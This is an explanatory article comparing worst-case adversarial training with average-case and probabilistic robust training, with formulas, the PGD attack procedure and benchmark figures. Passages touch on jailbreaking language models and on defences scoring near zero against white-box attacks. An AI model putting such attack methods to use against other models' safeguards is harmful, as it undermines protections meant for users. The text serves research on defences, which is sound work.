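# Worst-case and average-case robust training when attackers may not be fully rational

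## How robust training represents an attacker

Robust training is a family of methods for building machine-learning models that keep working when something alters their inputs. The cause may be a person who wants the model to fail, such as a spammer who rewords a message to get it past a filter, or it may be fog, a shaking camera or street noise. The field grew quickly after researchers showed in 2013 that image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, could fail on a picture they had handled correctly once someone had changed its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change.

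Nobody can train a model to withstand every conceivable input, so each method is based on assumptions about the attacker. These assumptions are built into the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimize.

### Three training objectives

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. It takes an input x, such as a photograph, and guesses the correct label y, such as "cat". The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the guess is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Developers usually train with a smoother loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. Training searches for values of θ that make the loss small across a large collection of examples, each a pair of x and y.

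In the formulas below, E is the mean over examples and δ is a change to the input. S is the perturbation set, the set of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make. P is a fixed probability distribution over changes, such as random noise on every pixel.

| Kind of training | Quantity to minimise by adjusting θ |
|---|---|
| Standard | E [ L(θ, x, y) ] |
| Worst-case | E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |
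| Average-case | E [ mean over δ drawn from P of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |

Standard training does not model an attacker. Worst-case training, which most of the literature calls adversarial training, got its usual form from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which traces this kind of minimum-of-a-maximum problem back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Average-case training is older in machine learning. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) presents all three objectives side by side and dates the average-case one to a 1992 technique for adding randomly altered copies of examples to the training data.

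Read from the inside out, the worst-case formula starts with the attacker. For a fixed θ, the attacker looks at the model and one input, then picks from S the change that raises the loss most. The developer then adjusts θ to lower the mean of the resulting losses. In practice, training alternates between these two steps, with a search algorithm looking for damaging changes in place of the attacker.

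In the average-case formula, P does not depend on the model's parameters θ, so it gives no extra probability to changes that exploit the model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call worst-case changes "classifier-tailored" and average-case changes "classifier-agnostic".

Each objective has a matching measure of success. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model handles correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still handles correctly after a specified attack has searched for an error. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a prediction stays correct under randomly drawn changes. The last two measures can differ sharply for the same picture. If one in a thousand allowed changes makes the model mislabel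 the picture, and all the changes are equally likely, its probabilistic robustness is 99.9%. But if the attack finds that change, the picture counts as a failure in adversarial accuracy.

Worst-case performance is also much harder to measure than average-case performance. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws will often give a decent estimate of the average case, but no amount of ordinary sampling can establish the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searching deliberately might find one, which is a reason to study worst cases even where nobody expects an attack.

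The formula for worst-case training takes the maximum over changes to each input, but it still averages over the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues note that the accuracy figures researchers report are also "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". For example, one model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks. An attacker who can only slightly alter a random photograph would therefore fail 46% of the time, but one who can also choose the photograph can pick from the other 54% and succeed every time.

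Robust training takes the maximum inside the mean, so the attacker can choose a different change for each input. If the maximum were outside the mean, the attacker would have to use the same change on every input and would be much weaker.

### What an attacker wants, can do and manages to choose

Security researchers write down their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they treat it as part of the defence because, without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. A slightly different division is more useful for studying whether attackers are rational. It separates what attackers want, what they can do (which covers both knowledge and capabilities), and how reliably they pick their best option. The usual list leaves out reliability because the maximum in the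 training objective already represents an attacker who always picks the best option.

The worst-case objective counts any error as a success for the attacker. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the model's developer. Many attackers have narrower aims. Someone who writes a malicious program wants a detector to label it harmless and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program by mistake. Researchers call an attack targeted if it succeeds only by producing a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer counts. Other aims fall outside the three formulas. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists disrupting a system's availability and extracting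 private information alongside forcing wrong outputs. The robust training described above addresses only wrong outputs, and only those caused by someone who alters inputs after training has finished.

The perturbation set S defines which changes the attacker can make. For images, S commonly contains every change that alters no pixel's value by more than a small amount ε. This rule is precise and convenient, but it only roughly matches what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most pictures it is a large change by this kind of measure. Gilmer and colleagues describe several less restricted kinds of attacker that fit actual cases better. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match may crop or refilm the video in obvious ways, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, without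 having to start from a given one. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face may present anything at all.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues say that the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries. They call black-box attacks the most practical because these need only ordinary user access. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

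The order of moves and the number of attempts also matter. In the worst-case objective, the developer moves first and the attacker responds. If the attacker has to commit first, the developer is much better off, because it can collect samples of the attack and train on them. The formulas don't include the number of attempts, but each implies one. The maximum over S is the most damage an attacker could do with unlimited attempts, while the mean over P is the expected damage from a single blind attempt.

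The worst-case objective assumes that every example faces a perfectly reliable attacker. Such an attacker, called a maximiser, always picks the option that best serves their goal. Actual training only approximates a maximiser. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, meaning that no known method solves all such problems efficiently. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the possible damage, because the worst case is at least as bad as what the attack found. A mathematical certificate, where available, gives an upper bound, though often a loose one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats an attack as a search procedure, which may fail because the model is robust or because the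 search missed a harmful change.

The gap between the simulated attacker and a true maximiser can be wider with language models. The attacker typically writes a jailbreak, a prompt meant to draw out an answer the model was trained to refuse. S and L are both hard to define here, because text has no obvious equivalent of "at most ε per pixel", the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. In early 2025 Schwinn and colleagues reported that automated attacks on language models still did worse than human jailbreakers, which suggests that a model that had withstood automated search had not faced anything close to the maximum.

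### Four ways of not being a maximiser

The claim that attackers are "not fully rational", or do not look for the worst case, can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different change to the training objective.

An attacker may not have the goal that worst-case training assumes. Ehrenberg and colleagues define a strategic opponent who can make the same perturbations as the standard adversary but maximises their own utility, which depends on the true label and the label the model gives. For example, a seller on an online marketplace wants a product to look more expensive than it is, and never cheaper. This seller is fully rational, and worst-case training is wrong only about what they maximise.

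An attacker may also want to do the greatest possible damage but be unable to find the attack that does it. They may lack access to the model's parameters, run out of permitted queries, use a poor search method or have only a few hours. These limits depend on the attacker's circumstances as much as on the attacker, and they can change quickly if someone publishes a better tool.

An attacker may also make mistakes, sometimes choosing a worse option despite knowing the options and having some idea of their value. Economists often model this behaviour with quantal response, a rule under which better options are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the attacker favours better options, from 0, where the choice is random, to infinity, where the attacker always chooses the best one.

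Finally, there may be no attacker at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test of this case from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, frost and compression artefacts, at five levels of severity each. These corruptions are not chosen to exploit the model's weak points, so the natural measure is average performance, weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. This is almost the same as the average-case objective.

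When a spammer sends a clumsily disguised message, it can be hard to tell whether they didn't need a better disguise, hadn't found one, or chose badly that day. The reason matters to a developer because it affects the risk of misspecification, a mismatch between the attacker assumed in training and the attacker met in use. A defence built around weak disguises may keep working against a spammer who doesn't need better ones, as long as their aims stay the same, but against a spammer who hasn't yet found a better disguise, it lasts only until they do.

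### Two defences and three options

The worst-case and average-case objectives can disagree even with a single input and three possible attacks. Suppose a developer chooses defence A or defence B, and the attacker then picks one of the three attacks. The table shows the developer's losses in arbitrary units.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 6 |
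| Defence B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If all three options are equally likely, A is better, with an expected loss of 2.67 against B's 4. If the attacker always finds the most damaging option, B is better, with a loss of 4 against A's 6. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, report the standard complaints that worst-case training gives "too much" attention to the worst case and that average-case training is "not robust enough". Both complaints fit the table, since B's loss is 3 units higher than A's on two of the options and only 2 lower on option 1, while A leaves option 1 exposed to any attacker who looks for it.

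## The case for training against the strongest attack

Supporters of worst-case training would pick defence B, which loses 4 units whichever option the attacker takes. They argue that a model changes little after release, while attackers can study it for as long as they like. Not every attacker has to be skilled, because one who finds the weak point can tell the others. Defence A's average loss of 2.67 applies only until attackers find option 1, and the developer has little control over when that happens.

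### Why assume that the attacker knows the design

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, the designer of a cipher should assume that the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put this more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". The designer can rely on the key staying secret because it is small and its owner can change it in a moment. Many people have to know the design, and it is hard to replace once it leaks.

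It isn't obvious what the key would be in a machine-learning model. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input qualify, but a single random vector that it adds to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. A model's parameters also make a poor key, since replacing them means training again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, is a little more lenient. It allows the defender to hide the parameters, but holds that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, and submit queries.

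The rule also has a practical justification. Many attacks follow the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss changes as each part of the input changes. Some defences distort these numbers, so these attacks miss damaging inputs. Those inputs still exist, though, and an attacker who knows about the distortion can find them by querying the model or using a different loss function. Carlini and colleagues therefore see very little value in testing a defence against attackers who don't know it is there.

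Researchers disagree about whether slowing an attacker down counts as protection. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Schwinn and colleagues would include computational effort when defining what an attacker can do, because real attacks take resources. The two positions are compatible if protection depends on how much time or money a defence adds to an attack, since nine extra seconds will stop hardly anyone but an extra million dollars per attack would stop most people.

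### A limit on the damage from every weaker attacker

A developer who knew how attackers choose could train against exactly that behaviour. Worst-case training avoids having to find out. Suppose an attacker picks changes from the perturbation set S by any rule at all, and let q be the resulting probabilities. Then for every model and every example:

mean over δ drawn from q of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

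This holds because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. The probabilities q may depend on the model, the input, or the attacker's budget or mood, so the inequality covers attackers who guess, run out of queries or make mistakes. It also covers rational attackers with their own aims, provided L measures the harm they do to the developer. Carlini and colleagues rely on a version of this when they note that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the other way round.

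The inequality only gives a ceiling, however, and doesn't show that the model with the lowest ceiling is the best. In the example with two defences, let p be the probability that the attacker picks option 1. Defence A then loses 1 + 5p on average and defence B always loses 4, so B is better only if p is above 60%. Someone who favours A has to argue that p is low and will stay low. Someone who favours B can reply that p will rise as soon as an attacker publishes what they found.

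### Worst-case training step by step

Mądry and colleagues set out the usual procedure in 2017. They called the attack in it projected gradient descent, although from the attacker's side it climbs, since the aim is to raise the loss. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, S allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and training went as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and move each one to a random starting point inside its perturbation set.
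2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and change every pixel value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the set, by returning any value that has gone too far to the nearest allowed one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels. Then start again with the next batch.

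In symbols, steps 2 and 3 together are

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_old, y)) )

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the picture, α is the step size and Π is the projection. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose it starts at 105 and the loss rises as it gets brighter. The first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, and the projection then returns it to 108. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the picture reverse the sign of its gradient.

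Step 5 treats the worst alteration as fixed, even though changing θ also changes which alteration is worst. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, this still works if the loss is smooth enough, because the direction that lowers the ordinary loss at the worst alteration also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss functions have kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

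The repeated small steps matter. An earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against it with a large ε, the networks fitted themselves to the narrow range of pictures it produces and had no robustness to the repeated-step attack. Network size matters too, because a robust classifier has to get a whole box of pictures around each example on the right side of its boundaries, while an ordinary one only has to get the example itself there. Small networks that could learn the task by standard training put every picture in the same class when they were trained against the strong attack.

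With a large enough network, the method worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with standard training got 99.2% of unmodified digits right but only 6.4% of digits altered by the one-step attack. After worst-case training, a network got 89.3% right under the strongest attack the researchers tried.

### Two limits of the guarantee

If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no change in the allowed set S can make the model get that example wrong, because the worst-case loss is the maximum over S. This guarantee is the main attraction of training against the strongest attack. But it covers only changes in S, and the developer needs to know the true maximum to rely on it.

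Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply once an attacker could go slightly further. Carlini and colleagues defend sets of small pixel changes as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about how the model will perform against such an attacker, because S, the set of allowed changes, doesn't cover cases like a spammer writing a new message from scratch.

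Finding the true maximum is harder. The same CIFAR-10 classifier was 56.1% accurate against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Its accuracy fell only because the search improved, and a still better search might lower it further.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their search was coming close to the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the searches had ended far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated and much worse change might exist. They also compared their attacker to the one in modern cryptography, who can do only a feasible amount of computation. The inequality above requires no assumptions about the attacker, but I think this comparison implies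 that training in practice assumes attackers won't search much better than the developer did.

For language models, there is a wide gap between the attacks a search can find and the robustness anyone can prove. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses attacks and mathematical certificates to narrow the range in which the true worst-case robustness can lie. Most of the non-random defences tested had close to 0% robustness against white-box attacks designed to beat them. For some defences that randomly alter the prompt, the paper calculates a lower limit on robustness by treating the attacker's choice as a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most value into a limited space. It also cautions that a score near zero doesn't make a defence useless in practice. A defence can fail against the best possible attack and still stop most of the attacks that people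 send.

### When the model and the attacker chase each other

Even a perfect search for the strongest attack doesn't ensure that training produces a robust model. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat training as a game in which the attacker finds the worst change to the input for the current model, and the developer then finds the best model against that change. They prove that this process may never converge, even though a robust solution exists.

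Their proof uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and predicts the label, +1 or −1, from the sign of the total. Each feature has an average of μ when the label is +1 and −μ when it is −1. The attacker can shift any feature by up to ε. If μ is no larger than ε, the attacker can cancel or reverse the feature's connection with the label. Balcan and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

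Suppose μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, and the model starts with a positive weight on this feature. For examples labelled +1, the attacker lowers the feature by 0.02, which moves its average from 0.01 to −0.01. When the developer fits a new model to the altered examples, the feature's weight turns negative because its average now has the opposite sign from the label. The attacker responds by raising the feature by 0.02, so its average becomes 0.03, and the developer's next model has a positive weight again. The weight can reach zero in some rounds, but Balcan and colleagues show that with enough non-robust features, and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the model as a whole never converges.

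The robust solution is to ignore the feature. If the attacker shifts it by exactly 0.01, its average is zero under both labels, so the developer's best weight is zero. The attacker then gains nothing by shifting the feature differently. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has the same model. Taking turns doesn't reach this equilibrium because the attacker always shifts the feature by the full 0.02, which gives the developer a reason to reverse the sign of the feature's weight.

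Balcan and colleagues tested this with 2,000 weak features of this kind and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The model from alternating training classified every unmodified example correctly but had an adversarial accuracy of zero. Because the attacker's best response to a linear model has a simple formula, they then put that formula into the loss and minimised the result directly. In effect, this penalises each unit of weight on a feature by ε, which is more than a non-robust feature contributes on average. The resulting model was 70% accurate with or without an attack.

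A second experiment, on telling handwritten zeros from ones, helps show where alternating training goes wrong. When the developer took five gradient steps per round, the direct method reached about 80% adversarial accuracy after ten rounds, and alternating training reached about 20%. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well. Alternating training's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. By Danskin's theorem, one step is safe because a small step against the current worst case also lowers the true worst-case loss. Further steps fit the model to the same examples, which were chosen to attack an earlier version of it.

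Mądry and colleagues compute a new attack before each update, so their procedure is closer to the one-step version. The result is a reason not to fit a model too closely to the most recently observed attack. It doesn't show that worst-case training fails for neural networks, and the steadily falling losses reported in 2017 suggest that it often works.

### Worst-case thinking with and without an opponent

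People also plan for the worst when nobody is attacking them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons for doing so, which he thinks researchers often confuse. He writes about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, but the reasons are general. The table lists each reason and the kind of evidence that would weaken it.

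| Reason to assume the worst | Needs an opponent? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | Yes | Nobody is selecting for failures, or the failures are too hard to find |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | No | Bad outcomes are rare |
| You want a solution that works in every setting | No | The pessimistic version of the problem has no solution |
| Your work makes most difference if things are worse than you expect | No | You already expect failure to be more likely than success |
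| Many unlikely problems could each ruin the result | No | There are few such problems |
| People's plans are usually too optimistic | No | These planners have a good record |

The rarity of a failure is irrelevant only when an opponent is searching for it. Shlegeris argues that when something capable is looking for disastrous actions, the fact that few possible actions are disastrous is no reason to think things will probably be fine. When nothing is looking for them, he says, the risk depends on how common bad outcomes are, and their existence alone proves little.

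The wish for a general solution comes from cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message. They didn't believe this was usually true, but a method that survives such an eavesdropper also works in every easier case. Where extra work makes the most difference depends on the odds of success. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, extra effort changes it most near 50%, so someone who expects to succeed should prepare for worse conditions than they expect, and someone who expects to fail should prepare for better ones.

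Many unlikely problems can together make a failure likely. If 100 independent things could go wrong, each with a 1% chance, at least one will go wrong about 63% of the time. A commenter on the post described a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services. Each service worked at least 95% of the time, but the software was still down very often.

Carlini and colleagues give two motives for worst-case research that involve no attacker. One is to find rare failures that random testing would miss. The other is to measure how far machines are from human abilities, since small changes can push a classifier below the accuracy of random guessing on pictures that people still recognise easily. Both are better reasons for testing against the worst case than for training against it. If nobody is selecting for failures, preventing one that happens one time in a billion may not be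 worth any loss of accuracy on the rest, but the worst-case objective gives it the same weight as one that happens every other time.

Another commenter argued that a security mindset means giving each failure a realistic probability, allowing for the possibility that someone may make an unlikely one happen, rather than focusing on the worst case. This is similar to the argument about p, the chance that an attacker picks option 1. It implies that worst-case training is a good approximation only where such a person is likely to appear.

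### Whether worst-case problems have solutions

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the comments that most worst-case assumptions make a learning problem impossible. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible relationship between inputs and labels. Learning works only because the future resembles the past in some way, and an opponent who controls everything can remove that resemblance. He did think it reasonable to make one part of the problem worst-case and leave the rest unchanged.

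In worst-case training, the attacker controls only δ, while the pictures and their labels still come from an ordinary collection. As S grows, robustness becomes impossible again. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey, so that no classifier could do better than guess. Steinhardt also predicted that the techniques of the time could not make language models fully robust, and that stopping even a fairly restricted attacker would be impossible without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. The near-zero scores from 2025 fit the first prediction.

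One commenter replied that the target should be low regret, where regret is a learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a forecaster divides their trust among d advisers for T rounds, while an opponent decides how well each adviser does. The opponent can make every adviser wrong, so nobody can guarantee accurate forecasts. But known methods keep the regret within a constant multiple of √(T log d), whatever the opponent does. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts the guaranteed limit on regret per round to a tenth. The same commenter hoped that a robot never deliberately killing its owner might be a similarly sensible worst-case goal, though whether anyone can achieve it was an open question.

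Low regret guarantees performance only relative to the advisers, so if every adviser is terrible, a forecaster with no regret is terrible too. Another commenter, David Dalrymple, observed that worst-case problems can be too easy, because brute-force search is already optimal by the worst-case standard. Steinhardt answered that people need an acceptable solution, and that the best worst-case solution is usually unacceptably bad. He granted that a solution that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, by the same inequality that supports worst-case training, but he questioned how often such a solution exists.

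## The case for withstanding most perturbations rather than all

If acceptable worst-case solutions are rare, a developer can relax the robustness requirement slightly. Robey and colleagues propose training a model to withstand most of the changes in the perturbation set S, while letting it fail on a small fraction ρ of them. They argue that rare changes cause most of the accuracy loss in worst-case training. Other fields have long made similar tradeoffs. Control engineers, for example, often design a system to stay within its limits with high probability, because a design that could never exceed them would be too cautious to be useful.

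### Ignoring the worst few changes

The method needs a probability distribution over S, usually the uniform one, under which all allowed changes are equally likely. Worst-case training uses the highest loss in S. Robey and colleagues instead use the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a fraction ρ of the changes. They call this number the ρ-essential supremum, and it is a quantile of the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, an example counts as a failure only when more than a fraction ρ of the changes make the model wrong.

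In the earlier example of two defences and three equally likely options, setting ρ to one third lets the developer ignore the worst option. Defence A's score falls from 6 to 1 while defence B's stays at 4, so the developer picks A.

A quantile is awkward to train on, partly because it stays the same however bad the ignored losses get. Robey and colleagues therefore train on an upper bound for it called conditional value at risk, which is the mean of the worst fraction ρ of losses. Investors use it to describe how much a portfolio loses on its worst days. Suppose there are 100 equally likely changes to a picture, of which 95 give a loss of 0.1, four give a loss of 2 and one gives a loss of 10. The mean is 0.275 and the maximum is 10. With ρ at 5%, the quantile is only 0.1, but the conditional value at risk is (4 × 2 + 10) / 5 = 3.6. With ρ at 100% it equals the mean, and as ρ approaches zero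 it approaches the maximum, so lowering ρ moves the objective from average-case to worst-case.

Conditional value at risk also exactly equals the most damage an attacker can do on average if they can make any change up to 1/ρ times as likely as it would be by chance. In the example, 1/ρ is 20, so the attacker can raise the probability of each change from 1% to at most 20%. Their best plan is to choose evenly among the five worst changes, which again gives 3.6. Training on this objective prepares a model for an attacker who can only roughly target the worst changes, but not for one who can pick out a single change in a million.

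### Training without an attack

The procedure relies on another way of writing conditional value at risk:

minimum over α of [ α + (1/ρ) · mean over δ of max(0, L(θ, x + δ, y) − α) ]

Here α is a threshold, and the second term measures how far losses go above it. The best α is the quantile itself. Training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and give each one its own threshold α.
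2. Draw M random changes to each picture and compute the losses.
3. Raise α if more than a fraction ρ of the losses reach it, and lower it if fewer do. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
4. Adjust the parameters θ to reduce the amount by which losses exceed α. Then start again with the next batch.

With 20 draws and ρ at 10%, the threshold settles where about two losses are above it. If five are above it, step 3 raises it by 1.5 times the step size, and if none are, step 3 lowers it by one step size. Only the draws above the threshold affect step 4, so the model learns from the worst of the randomly drawn changes.

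Finding α is a convex problem for any model, so the search can't get stuck at a false minimum, a guarantee that the search for the worst change to a picture lacks. Robey and colleagues also describe their method as needing considerably less computation than worst-case training, but this depends on the settings. In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed both on the same network. With 20 random draws per picture, Robey and colleagues' method took 61 seconds per pass through the training data, while worst-case training with a ten-step attack took 30 seconds. Plain noise training, the average-case method with one random draw per picture, took three seconds.

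### Why the last fraction costs so much

Robey and colleagues prove their main result for an idealised problem with two classes. Each input consists of d numbers, and the inputs in each class form a round Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud. A flat boundary separates the two clouds, and the allowed changes move an input by a distance of at most ε.

An input has to be at least ε from the decision boundary to withstand every change of length up to ε. If it only has to withstand all but a fraction ρ of those changes, it can be closer, as long as no more than that fraction of the ball around it crosses the boundary. In high dimensions the required distance is very short, shrinking in proportion to 1/√d, because a random change spreads its length over d directions and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers’ robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already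 reported a gap of this size, finding that the classifiers it studied were more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √d.

Suppose that the classes are equally common, that each cloud's centre is two standard deviations from the boundary, and that ε is one standard deviation. With 3,072 dimensions, as many as there are values in a CIFAR-10 picture, Robey and colleagues' formula gives approximately these results:

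| The model must withstand | Distance needed from the boundary (standard deviations) | Lowest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0 | 2.3% |
| 99% of changes | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| All but one change in a million | 0.09 | 2.8% |
| All changes | 1 | 15.9% |

Almost all of the loss in accuracy comes from requiring the model to withstand the last millionth of perturbations. As d grows, the gap between the first row and either of the middle rows shrinks towards zero, while the gap between the first and last rows stays the same. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition at ρ = 0. They also construct learning problems where a model needs no more examples to withstand most perturbations than it needs for standard training, but many more to withstand all of them.

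When the classes are equally common, the same boundary is best in all four rows, so the table shows how hard each requirement is to meet, not how much accuracy is lost by training for it. Worst-case training does reduce accuracy when one class is more common, because the best worst-case boundary then moves towards the rarer class and the model guesses the common one too often. The requirements in the middle rows are easy to meet because an ordinary classifier already withstands nearly all random changes in this problem, and the changes that defeat it are so rare that hardly anyone would encounter one without looking for it.

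### A good bargain only against chance

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, with the same limit on pixel changes as Mądry and colleagues. They drew 100 random changes for each test picture, so a picture counts as robust to 99% of changes if the model misclassified at most one of the 100 changed versions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Robust to 90% of random changes | Robust to 99% of random changes |
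|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Average-case (random noise) | 94.21% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 79.19% |
| Worst-case | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

If random noise is the only danger, probabilistic training is clearly better than worst-case training here. Out of 10,000 pictures, the probabilistic model gets 944 more right when the pictures are unaltered, and 623 more pass the 99% test. But against an attack that follows the gradient, it gets only 71 right, compared with 4,707 for the worst-case model.

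These results are compatible because the 99% test allows a model to fail on one change in a hundred and does not account for who chooses the change. Unlike the worst-case guarantee, a limit on ρ holds only for the distribution that the developer sampled from, and an attacker can concentrate on the changes that make the model fail. Even someone who guesses blindly may find one of those changes with enough attempts.

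Whether probabilistic training is worthwhile also depends on how much accuracy worst-case training gives up. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, worst-case training had 99.16% clean accuracy and 94.45% adversarial accuracy. Probabilistic training raised clean accuracy by 0.16 percentage points and accuracy on the 99% test by 0.20 points, but adversarial accuracy fell to 26.03%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a newer worst-case method called DALE reached 93.85% clean accuracy, compared with 95.00% for probabilistic training. Probabilistic training also scored about 2.5 points higher on the 99% test, but almost 49 points lower on adversarial accuracy. Few developers would accept either trade-off unless they were sure that nobody would attack.

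In principle, a developer who worries about attackers could choose a smaller ρ. Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ raised adversarial accuracy and somewhat reduced clean accuracy, but they measured adversarial accuracy only with projected gradient descent, the repeated-step attack described earlier. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model with the same objective, it classified 41.8% of examples correctly against ten steps of that attack, 33.5% against twenty, and none against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss function. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to mislead one kind of search. Random draws almost never land in a region that makes up a millionth of S, so training on them can do little to remove it.

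### Does worst-case training give the same protection for free?

Worst-case training should also help against noise, since it limits the damage that any allowed change can do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that it helps enough to leave little practical need to train specifically against random changes. Their benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 models, seven image datasets and ten network architectures.

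PRBench's main example is ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. PRBench measures the size of a change on a scale from 0 to 1, so the training limit of 8 out of 255 is a radius of about 0.03. At that radius, the worst-case model passed the 99% test on 98.0% of pictures, and a model trained on uniform noise passed on 94.9%. At a radius of 0.12, almost four times as large, the worst-case model kept the right answer on 94.9% of random draws and the noise-trained model on 70.5%. PRBench concludes that worst-case training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", but that training for probabilistic robustness doesn't provide worst-case robustness. The second claim is hard to dispute, since the noise-trained model got only 0.05% of pictures right against a 20-step attack.

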